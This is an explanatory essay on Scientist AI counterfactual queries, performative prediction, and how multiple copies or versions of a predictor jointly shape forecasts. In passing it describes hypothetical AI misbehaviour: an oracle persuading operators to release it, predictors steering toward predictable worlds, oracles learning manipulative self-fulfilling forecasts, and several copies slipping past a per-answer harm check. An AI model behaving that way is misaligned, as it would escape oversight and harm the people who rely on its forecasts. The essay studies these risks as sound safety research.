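# Other copies and earlier versions in a Scientist AI's counterfactual answers

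## Asking a Scientist AI what would happen without its answer

A Scientist AI is a proposed AI that estimates how probable statements about the world are, without pursuing any goal in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own toward a goal. They share a long-standing worry in AI safety that a machine pursuing almost any goal will do better at it by staying switched on and gaining power. A machine that only explains and predicts should have no reason to do either.

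People act on what a trusted forecaster tells them, so a Scientist AI that only answers questions can still change the events it is asked about. One remedy is the counterfactual query, which asks what would happen if the system's answer had no influence on the world. But such a system would seldom run alone. In the imagined world, other copies, earlier versions and similar models would still be answering questions, and their answers would resemble the one whose influence the query excludes.

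### The Predictor

The 2025 design has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) restates the proposal formally around a single component, the Predictor. It takes a query, which consists of a statement y and a context x, and returns a probability, Q(y | x). In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account by the system's developer, LawZero, the Predictor might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

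That number is supposed to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The prior gives a starting weight to every causal model of the world that one could write down, favoring shorter ones. The models are then reweighted by how well they explain a fixed dataset, and the posterior probability of a statement is the weighted average of what they imply about it. Nobody can compute this exactly, so a neural network has to learn an approximation. Most text enters the dataset as a record of who said what, so a flat-earther's claim counts as evidence about flat-earthers, and the shape of the Earth still has to be inferred. The prior and the dataset together determine the posterior, regardless of what answer anyone wants, but it can still be wrong about the world if there is little evidence.

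The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and identical queries give the same result. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described each query as using a "fresh instance". An instance is one run of a Predictor on one query, and a version is a Predictor trained on a particular dataset.

Under the 2026 requirements, the training objective, the update rule and the choice among saved checkpoints also must not reward a Predictor for the effects of its released answers. If the developers later observe such effects, they may add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset and train a later version on it. The rule bars only training signals that favor some consequences over others, so the Predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers when queried about them.

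Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, controls what users see. The deployed answer is either a probability or, if releasing it fails a check for harm, an abstention.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, responded in 1954 with proofs that a forecast can account for the public's reaction and still be correct. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) in *Performative Prediction*, the proofs required only that the outcome respond continuously to the forecast, with no sudden jumps.

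A bank run shows how this works and what it leaves open. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the paper and decide whether to withdraw their money. Once p is in print, the actual probability of a run is

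f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints 30 percent, the chance of a run is 24.6 percent. If it prints 80 percent, the chance is 82.1 percent. The forecast matches the resulting chance only at 10, 60 and 90 percent. Each of these is a self-consistent answer, or fixed point, which is a prediction that remains correct after accounting for the effect of its own release. The one at 60 percent is unstable. A newspaper that kept revising its figure to match its readers' reaction would drift up to 90 percent if it started at 61, and down to 10 percent if it started at 59.

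So the facts about the bank and its depositors don't determine which forecast the AI should print. The bank will probably survive if the AI gives one answer and probably fail if it gives another, and the AI is well calibrated either way.

Rewarding accuracy does not help. The expected squared error at a self-consistent answer p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the calm bank to the failing one. A forecaster minimizing expected error would report 100 percent, which is not self-consistent. That report raises the chance of a run to 94.6 percent and cuts the expected error to 0.054, the lowest available. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule (a rule under which honest reporting scores best when forecasts have no effects), there are situations where the best-scoring report is not self-consistent. They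 also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an optimal report short of complete certainty is almost never self-consistent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is a safety problem. A model that steers toward accurate predictions steers toward predictable worlds, and "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones."

Nobody trains a Scientist AI on the results of its own releases, so it has no such score to pursue. Several values can still be self-consistent, however. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that "choosing among them is an act", and that a non-agentic system was not supposed to act.

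### Setting an answer and learning an answer

The consistency requirement for a Predictor relies on a distinction between conditioning and intervention that ordinary speech tends to blur. Conditioning means learning that a variable has some value, while intervention means setting the variable directly. Someone who notices that a barometer has fallen should think a storm more likely, because the low pressure that moved the needle also brings storms. If someone pushes the needle down with a finger, the forecast should stay the same because the weather hasn't changed. Conditioning changes beliefs about a variable's causes and about whatever else those causes produce, whereas an intervention, written do(X = x), changes the effects of X without changing its causes.

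A deployed answer behaves like the needle. If a good Predictor releases 90 percent for a bank run, we learn something about the bank, since the dataset presumably contained signs of trouble. Supposing that the figure was set to 90 by hand tells us nothing about the bank's books, so we only have to work out how depositors would react. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention in this sense, and Bengio and colleagues treat it the same way in the 2026 framework. Adding do(deployed answer = q) to a query may change the Predictor's probabilities for future variables but not for past ones.

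The consistency condition then reads

q = Q(y | x, do(deployed answer = q)).

The released value q must equal the probability that the Predictor gives to y assuming the Scaffold releases q. In the newspaper example, 10, 60 and 90 percent all meet this condition. In other cases, no value does. Suppose the government will rescue the bank whenever the printed figure is above 50 percent, and that a run has a 10 percent chance with a rescue and an 80 percent chance without one. Printing any figure up to 50 percent makes the chance of a run 80 percent, and printing any higher figure makes it 10 percent, so no printed figure can match the resulting chance of a run.

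Bengio and colleagues have the Scaffold handle both difficulties. Where several values pass, it chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. Where none passes, it can release the value with the smallest error. In the rescue example that value is 50 percent, which is still off by 30 points. The Predictor chooses nothing, because each supposed q has its own definite answer. This arrangement lets people inspect the choice, which is a gain, though the bank's fate still depends on somebody's criteria. Consistency is also a weak requirement. Perdomo proved that a forecaster allowed to randomize can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however people react to them, but also that such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

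All of this assumes that the Predictor can evaluate the suppositions correctly. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose training with questions of this form, which ask how probable an event would be if the system were to output q, for various values of q, even when it would actually output something else. They call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem.

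### Supposing the answer away

In section 3.7.4 of the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead allow queries about a future event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on reality, for example because someone deletes it immediately. If the bank has a 5 percent chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing, then 5 percent is the only correct answer to the counterfactual query, because the forecast cannot affect the event and so cannot make a different figure correct. The query's premise can be false, but it must be consistent with what the Predictor has learned, since a premise with probability zero would leave the answer undefined.

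The idea comes from the counterfactual oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* assumes the worst case, in which the oracle maximizes reward, is arbitrarily intelligent, and could give some answer that would persuade its operators to let it out. The design ensures that the oracle gains no reward from persuading them. With some small probability, an erasure occurs, and the answer goes unread to an automatic scorer, which waits for the event it predicts and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read its answer.

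Let E be the erasure, let I_E equal 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and let F be the quantity in question and o the oracle's answer. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Only the erased cases contribute, so the best answer is the expected value of F given E. In those cases nobody reads o, and o therefore cannot move F. The formula conditions on the erasure, but because chance alone triggers it, learning that it happened carries no news about the bank or anything else. Conditioning and intervention come to the same thing here, a convenience that disappears when one simply supposes an answer away.

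Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the answer, company number i earned 26 − i. When the answer was public, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the oracle's prediction. A company that would earn 6 with the answer hidden would therefore earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and its self-consistent forecast would be 10.5. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error went to zero on those but not on published forecasts. This is the intended result, because the design is meant to predict what happens when nobody has the answer.

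Such an oracle needs real erasures, and after each one people have to let events run their course without its advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the system's internal planning model, so none has to actually happen. The Scientist AI query moves them into the wording of the question. This is easier than carrying out real erasures, but it relies more on the Predictor's causal model, because the Predictor's claims about the world without its answer don't have to be tested against episodes in which the answer was erased.

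Heitzig thinks the question is misconceived. Whoever asks it intends to read the answer, so the premise that the answer has no influence is false, and where the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes the wrong world. The bank example supports his objection. If the counterfactual figure of 5 percent is published, the chance of a run becomes 8.5 percent by the formula above. This is a serious defect in a figure that people mean to rely on as it stands, but a much less serious one in a warning, because someone who asks what will go wrong if nobody intervenes hopes to make the answer false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that predictions of future risks ought to become self-negating prophecies.

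It is harder to decide how much the query removes. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe the imagined world in several ways: someone deletes the output, someone takes some mitigating action, the Scientist AI does not affect the rest of the world, or the Scientist AI does not exist. These descriptions differ little if there is only one instance. If there are many, deleting one output leaves every other instance running, whereas a world without the Scientist AI presumably has no instances.

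Section 3.7.4 also proposes running a second instance of the Scientist AI to assess whether revealing the first one's answer might cause harm. This assessment does not change the first one's prediction, but it can affect whether anyone reads it. Hubinger and colleagues, whom the section cites for the counterfactual query, wanted a further safeguard: the imagined world should contain no predictive models, or people there should ignore them all. Section 3.7.4 does not repeat that condition. The 2026 safety guarantee covers a single Predictor and leaves deployments with several interacting ones to future work. A depositor whose newspaper does not print the answer can put the same query to another instance of the same Predictor and will get the same number.

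## What counts as another instance of the same system

Suppose the newspaper asks the current version of a Predictor how likely a run on the bank is this month. Depositors could get a similar figure from several other places. A radio station may ask the same version the same question. A depositor may ask that version the question in other words, or ask a different one, such as whether the bank's cash machines will be empty by Friday. A credit union that never updated its software may still run last year's version, which was trained on less data. A rival developer may sell a different model trained on much of the same text. A columnist or a trading program may repeat the number the newspaper printed.

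People could call any of these "the AI's answer" in ordinary speech. They differ in why they match the newspaper's figure and in whether removing the newspaper's answer would also remove them.

### One variable for each query and dataset

The notation in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 framework offers a way to classify copies, although they did not write the framework for that purpose. They treat each deployed answer as a variable in the causal model of the world, like rain in Montreal, and write it Q̃ₙ(y | x). The tilde marks what the Scaffold releases, as opposed to what the Predictor computes. The statement is y, the context is x, and n is the number of observations in the dataset behind that version. There is one variable for every combination of x, y and n, with no further index for the user, machine or hour. The classification below is an interpretation of these definitions.

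| Source of the figure | Place in the notation | Does setting the newspaper's answer set this one? |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, same query | The same variable | Yes |
| Same version, different query | Same n, different x or y | No |
| Earlier version | Smaller n | No |
| Another developer's model | An ordinary event, with no Q̃ of its own | No |
| Someone repeating the answer | An ordinary event caused by the newspaper's answer | No, but it changes as a result |

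An intervention on Q̃ₙ(y | x) therefore fixes the answer for everyone who puts that query to that version. If the newspaper and the radio station both ask, one intervention covers both, whereas deleting the output on one screen would affect only one of them.

It is also easy to get around. Statements in the framework are strings of text, so a paraphrase or negation is a separate query with its own variable. If an intervention replaces the answer about a run with an abstention, a depositor can still ask how likely it is that there will be no run, receive 95 percent, and infer a 5 percent chance of a run. The columnist does not create this problem, because her figure is an effect of the newspaper's answer and she has nothing to copy in the imagined world.

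The notation also allows a broader intervention. Without its arguments, Q̃ stands for the whole function from queries to releases, and the safety analysis sets that whole function when evaluating how likely harm is if the Scaffold deploys a given guarded Predictor. Setting the function to abstention would cover every paraphrase and negation of a query put to one version, but last year's version and the rival's model would continue answering queries.

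The notation does not distinguish some systems that could differ in practice. Training involves chance, such as random initial weights, so two runs on the same dataset could produce slightly different Predictors with the same n. Two companies could also put the same Predictor in Scaffolds with different harm thresholds. One might then release a prediction of 5 percent where the other abstains, and a single variable cannot hold both values. The definition covers the predictions released by "an SAI System" for a fixed dataset, so it seems to assume that only one system is in use.

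### Why answers agree without contact

The columnist's number matches the newspaper's because she read the newspaper. The other sources' numbers would match it, more or less closely, even if nobody there had seen the newspaper.

A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input, although it is hard to say which physical processes count as running the same program. Current language models are not fully deterministic. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons why repeated runs of one model give different forecasts: deliberate randomness in sampling, changes in web search results, and small numerical variations in the computation that operators generally cannot switch off. Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor as a function, which rules out such variation in theory. In practice, its builders would still have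 to eliminate it, including any variation from the Explainer, a component that samples possible explanations for the Predictor to average over.

When two different queries go to the same version, the same weights compute both answers. If the network has learned something false about deposit insurance, the mistake can distort its figures for both the cash machines and the run. Correct answers are also related, because the training objective favors probabilities that are consistent with one another.

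Earlier versions and rival models have different weights, but they share data. This links Scientist AIs unusually strongly because the prior and the dataset determine the posterior. Two Predictors that started from different random weights and never exchanged anything should therefore approach the same probability. An earlier version lacks only the later records, some of which may describe the effects of that version's answers, and it should differ from the current version only where those records matter. A rival developer might choose a different prior or sort its text differently, which would make its model's answers less similar.

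Finally, forecasters may agree because they are right, just as two barometers from unrelated factories show the same reading because they measure the same air pressure. Nobody would want to remove this source of agreement, because making two forecasts more accurate also tends to make them more alike.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The available measurements come from ordinary language models, mostly from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, so that agreement on correct answers would not count. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random.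 On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. There, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even after the analysis allowed for these factors.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models failing the same question chose the same wrong option, often an attractive one, 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. Two models with no common ancestry could choose the same wrong option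 because it is tempting, so a shared mistake does not by itself show that they share data or code.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the accuracy of two models from the correlation of their errors. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

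p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 percent of those claims. Tests of 15 open-weight models, which used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, found an average error correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. At those correlations, the two models would both be wrong on 4.2 percent of false claims if they came from the same family and 3.3 percent if they came from different ones. A second opinion from another developer's model therefore helps, but not by much. In the actual data, the overlap was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them, and using another type of classifier reversed the order.

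Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors that can be detected without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, but a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one can't be distinguished from a correct model this way. Classifiers trained on both halves of each pair mostly made this second kind of error. Looking for contradictions is therefore a poor way to catch shared errors among Scientist AIs, because their training is supposed to remove contradictions.

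Results for pairs can also understate how often larger groups fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, code and science, every model failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice versions of the same science questions, that rate was close to zero, so the amount of shared failure depends partly on the question format.

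Forecasting is closer to what a Predictor does. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), models from seven developers forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. Their probabilities for a win, draw or loss had an average pairwise correlation of 0.943, and averaging the seven forecasts barely improved on a typical model's forecast. But the best model, with web access two hours before kickoff, did about as well as the bookmakers. Much of the agreement may simply reflect which team was stronger.

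Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tried to isolate the errors of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction platform Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three act as a single oracle with some noise. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters made independent random forecasts, averaging 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions of which half resolve yes, the correlation between their errors would still be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.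 Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

Agreement is also far from complete. On 113 Metaculus questions, Aitchison and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons. In 11 of them, a weighted combination of two weaker models matched or beat the strongest single one. That would be hard to explain if all the models made the same errors.

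These results are mostly about rival models, though the comparisons within families give a little evidence about earlier versions. They apply only loosely to a Scientist AI. It would not learn from human approval, which removes one suspected cause of shared error. But Predictors with the same prior and dataset would share a single target, which should make them more alike than today's competing models.

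For the counterfactual query, the agreement to measure is how similar the forecasts are, because depositors respond to the figures they can still read, whether right or wrong. Shared error matters more for the 2025 proposal to have another instance of the Scientist AI check whether an answer is safe to reveal. That instance gets a different query but uses the same weights, so it may miss the danger for the same reason the original did.

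None of these studies tested forecasts that could affect the events they predicted. A language model's forecast of a football match, for example, does not change how the footballers play. The bank run has several self-consistent answers, so separate models might not agree on one figure.

### Which answer is "my answer"?

Suppose the newspaper and the radio station both ask, in identical words, what would happen "if your answer had no influence". The newspaper has many more readers than the station has listeners, so the chance of a run might be 6 percent without the newspaper's answer and 8 percent without the station's. The two instances have the same weights and input, and no memory, so they will return the same number. If "your answer" means only the answer from the instance being asked, at least one of them will be wrong.

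Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which itself contains an indexical. Two lost campers can accept every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

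Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives an extreme case of this: two gods who know every fact about their world that can be stated without indexicals, but do not know which god they are. A Predictor with a perfect model of the world could be in the same position. It might know that the newspaper and the station had each started an instance, and what each would print, but have no way to tell which instance it was.

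Assigning odds to which instance it is would not resolve the Predictor's difficulty, because the other instance would compute the same odds. This is true however the odds should be set, which is disputed. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, with experiences indistinguishable from his own, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr. Evil. Weatherson replies in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) that such rules rest on confusing risk with uncertainty and lead to incoherent views in some cases.

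The obvious remedy is to drop the indexical and identify the answer by its place and time. This works better for a Predictor than it did for Perry, who had to realize that he was the shopper with the torn sack before he would straighten it. A Predictor has no such action to take. It can estimate what would happen without "the figure on the newspaper's front page on 3 March" even if it can't identify itself as the source of that figure.

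But the people asking have to supply the right description, and the Predictor may have no way to check it. Perry notes that a person's description of himself can be false, as when he has forgotten that he shaved off his beard. Similarly, a newspaper that pastes in last week's date will get a sensible answer about the wrong front page. The date is also needed if the newspaper asks the same question on Monday and again on Friday, because a Predictor without memory cannot tell from the question alone which run it is in. Elga describes a similar case in which a man, O'Leary, wakes at 1:00 and 2:00, has forgotten the first awakening by the second, and so cannot tell on waking which time it is.

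The other option is to name the query, as the 2026 notation does, by referring to the current version's answer to the question of whether there will be a run. This description covers both the newspaper and the station, so neither instance needs information about which one it is. However, a query cannot mention its own answer, because Bengio and colleagues build their formal language in stages, and each stage adds variables only for answers to queries from earlier stages. (Strictly, the language does not yet contain do(…) clauses, an extension they leave for later.) If the newspaper asks how likely a run is, supposing the system abstains on the plain question, the imagined world lacks the answer to the plain question. But the newspaper then prints the answer to the longer question, and nothing in the query excludes that answer's influence.

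The Scaffold could fix this with a method the consistency condition already uses. It could accept the newspaper's plain question, privately ask the Predictor the longer one, and release the result as the answer to the plain question. The answer missing from the imagined world and the answer in print would then be two values of the same variable. That variable also covers the radio station's answer, so the newspaper cannot use it to remove only its own answer.

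## How the remaining copies shape the answer when one is removed

Even if the newspaper publishes nothing, depositors in the imagined world still read the answers to reworded queries and the answers from last year's version and the rival's model. The newspaper's counterfactual figure therefore depends on those answers, which may in turn depend on what the newspaper publishes.

### A model with N copies

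Suppose N copies each publish a forecast of the same event, and the probability of the event is

a + b × (mean published forecast).

Here a is the probability of a bank run if no copy gives a forecast, b measures how strongly the public reacts to the forecasts, and a missing forecast counts as zero. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the probability of a run is 10 percent when no copy gives a forecast and 90 percent when every copy forecasts a run with certainty.

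Each copy gets a counterfactual query with single-instance removal: how likely is a run if this one answer is absent and the other copies answer as usual? The copies are alike, so they all return the same figure, q. In the world that each of them has to describe, N − 1 copies publish q and one publishes nothing, so the mean forecast is q(N − 1)/N. The answer must satisfy

q = a + bq(N − 1)/N,

which gives

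q = a / (1 − b(N − 1)/N).

Under joint removal nobody publishes anything, and the answer is 10 percent for every N.

| Copies | Answer with one copy removed | Actual probability once all copies publish that answer | Error | Other copies' influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 18.0% | 8.0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 35.7% | 38.6% | 2.9 points | 25.7 points |
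| 100 | 48.1% | 48.5% | 0.4 points | 38.1 points |
| Limit | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points | 40.0 points |

If no copy were removed, the copies would look for a self-consistent answer, the solution to q = a + bq, which is 50 percent for any number of copies. When a single copy is removed, the answer approaches 50 percent as the number of copies, N, grows. With a hundred copies, asking the counterfactual question lowers the answer by less than two points.

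The last two columns show why the answers become more accurate as N grows. When all the copies publish q, they raise the chance of a run by bq in total. Each copy's answer includes the other copies' share of this, bq(N − 1)/N, but leaves out its own share, bq/N, which is the error. As N grows, the error shrinks and the included share grows. Heitzig's complaint that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world loses its force here, but only because the imagined world has become nearly the same as the real one, including its self-fulfilling forecasts. Joint removal gives up this accuracy to keep every copy's influence out of the answer, which is 8 points too low for every N once all the copies publish it.

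When the forecast is a warning, the remaining copies' influence can lower the answer instead. Suppose a blackout has a 90 percent chance if nobody forecasts it, and forecasts lead people to use less electricity, so that a = 0.9 and b = −0.8. A lone copy asked what would happen without its answer returns 90 percent. With two copies, each returns 64 percent, and with ten, each returns 52 percent, because people in the imagined world still hear the other copies' warnings. These lower figures would badly mislead officials who wanted to know how likely a blackout would be without any warning.

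### Two copies and a bank run

The linear model has a single answer for each N, but other patterns of reaction do not. Suppose the newspaper uses one copy and the radio station uses another. Depositors run on the bank if either copy forecasts a run, and otherwise the bank is safe.

If the newspaper had the only copy, the counterfactual answer would be 0, since nobody would run without a forecast. With two copies, removing one outlet's answer leaves a world where a run happens only if the other outlet forecasts one. Both copies can therefore be right if they both answer 0 or if they both answer 1. They also stay right after publication, so later accuracy checks would not show that anything had gone wrong.

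Counterfactual queries were supposed to prevent a lone copy's answer from making itself true, but here each copy's answer makes the other's true. The bank's finances favor neither outcome, so whatever leads the copies to one answer, perhaps an accident of training, also determines whether the bank survives. If both copies are removed together, the only possible answer is 0.

The problem can also appear when depositors react less sharply. The earlier formula for the newspaper's bank had self-consistent answers at 10, 60 and 90 percent. Suppose p in that formula is the mean of N identical forecasts, with silence again counted as zero. With up to 35 copies, single-instance removal has one consistent answer, between 8 and 10 percent. With 36 copies, 75 and 80 percent also become consistent. As the number of copies increases further, the three answers move back toward 10, 60 and 90 percent.

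The Scaffold's harm check might not catch this either. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the check withholds a prediction if releasing it, rather than abstaining, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) In the two-copy case where both forecast a run, the run happens whether or not the newspaper prints its forecast, so printing it adds no harm and the forecast passes. The station's forecast passes for the same reason.

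In the linear model, a lone copy's answer raises the chance of a run from 10 to 18 percent, an increase of 0.68 in log-odds. With an illustrative threshold of 0.5 in log-odds, the Scaffold withholds it. With ten copies, each release raises the chance only from 35.7 to 38.6 percent, an increase of 0.12, so the Scaffold releases all ten, even though together they raise the log-odds by 1.73. The framework's safety analysis also considers deploying a whole guarded Predictor at once, which would count all ten answers together if they came from one version, but not if they came from ten developers.

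### Oracles with separate erasures

The problem came up in an early online discussion of counterfactual oracles. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated Armstrong and O'Rourke's design in machine learning terms. An erased episode is a training episode, and the oracle must have no causal influence on that episode's correct answer, called the training label.

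One commenter on the post pointed out that several groups might independently build such oracles, for example to predict the stock market. Unless the groups arrange to use the same random numbers, when one oracle's answer is erased, the others' answers will usually be public, so each oracle trains on episodes that the others have influenced. In the commenter's example, an oracle that everyone believes forecasts that a company's stock will collapse by the end of the day, and the forecast causes the collapse.

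In the N-copy model, suppose each of ten oracles has a separate 1 percent chance of erasure. In the episodes from which one oracle learns, each of the other nine is public 99 percent of the time. The best answer to learn is then a / (1 − 0.99b × 9/10), or 34.8 percent, slightly below the 35.7 percent for single-instance removal. If all ten share one random draw, they are erased together and learn to answer 10 percent. A shared draw carries out joint removal in the real world, but it leaves everyone without forecasts at the same moments.

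Every oracle in this story meets Wei Dai's condition on labels because none influences its own, but the labels still depend on the other oracles. The commenter's argument shows that ten such oracles can learn a self-fulfilling forecast that none of them had any incentive to bring about. It doesn't support the commenter's conclusion that the oracles would eventually make manipulative predictions, because an oracle scored only when its own answer is unread gains nothing from influencing people with that answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise says that the safety of counterfactual oracles depends on interactions between multiple oracles, the exact counterfactual, and how the model implements it internally.

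### What is known about several predictors acting on one population

Multiplayer performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, studies this kind of feedback in general. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with examples such as competing map apps. Each app forecasts travel times, drivers use the forecasts to choose their routes, and the traffic that all the apps observe depends on all their forecasts. The apps retrain on what they observed, and the cycle repeats. At a performatively stable equilibrium, each app's model is already the best fit to the data that all the models jointly produce, so retraining changes nothing. For a single forecaster of a single event, such an equilibrium is a self-consistent answer.

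Narang and colleagues proved that if the feedback is weak enough, exactly one such equilibrium exists and repeated retraining converges to it. For each player they take a ratio that is larger when the data shift more in response to the players' models, and smaller when the player's loss rises more steeply as its model moves away from the best one. Their proof requires the square root of the sum of the squared ratios to be below 1. Later work has loosened this condition. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) does not rely on Narang and colleagues' measure of distance between distributions, but it still summarizes all the feedback in one number.

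*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a matrix to record who influences whom. The entry in row i and column j bounds how far a change in player j's model can move player i's best response. The spectral radius of this matrix is, roughly, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time it goes around the network. If it is below 1, there is one stable equilibrium and retraining converges to it at a geometric rate. This test can guarantee convergence in some cases where the older one can't. For example, if four forecasters are arranged in a ring and each responds only to the next, with strength 0.6, the spectral radius is 0.6, but the older measure is 1.2 and guarantees nothing.

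The N-copy model fits this framework. With no removal, every entry of the matrix is b/N and the spectral radius is b, or 0.8. Single-instance removal sets the diagonal entries to zero, because they represent each copy's effect on itself, and leaves the others unchanged. The radius falls to b(N − 1)/N, which is 0.72 for ten copies and 0.792 for a hundred. Suppose ten copies start with no published answers, and each then answers based on what the others published in the previous round. Their first four answers are 10, 17.2, 22.4 and 26.1 percent, and the remaining distance to 35.7 percent shrinks by 28 percent each round. The theorem guarantees that they will converge to 35.7 percent, but that doesn't make the figure desirable, since most of it comes from the copies' influence on one another.

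Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed noisy systems above the threshold in which every learner that sees only its own history accumulates error at a steady rate for a certain period. Sharing observations among the learners would not remove this obstacle. This is a worst case, and they do not claim that every system above the threshold behaves this way. The two-copy bank run falls outside their theorem for another reason. Depositors' behavior jumps from one extreme to the other, so no finite entry can bound the reaction.

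Even finding a stable point can be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, for a single predictor and feedback just around the threshold, the problem is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. No efficient method for that is likely to exist. The problem is easy for one bank's run probability, because a computer can try every percentage. The result matters more where thousands of answers affect one another. A lone copy's counterfactual query requires no search for a stable point, but leaving other copies in the imagined world makes the search necessary again.

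Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid these limits by letting predictors randomize. They assume each predictor uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss over time is nearly as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If someone picks a past round at random and redeploys every predictor's model from that round, no predictor could expect to do appreciably better by switching to one fixed model. This holds for any number of predictors, however strongly or abruptly the public reacts. But in the two-copy bank run, always answering 0 and always answering 1 both meet this standard. Farina and Perdomo also cite worst-case examples in which a stable solution has the highest possible loss once its own influence is counted.

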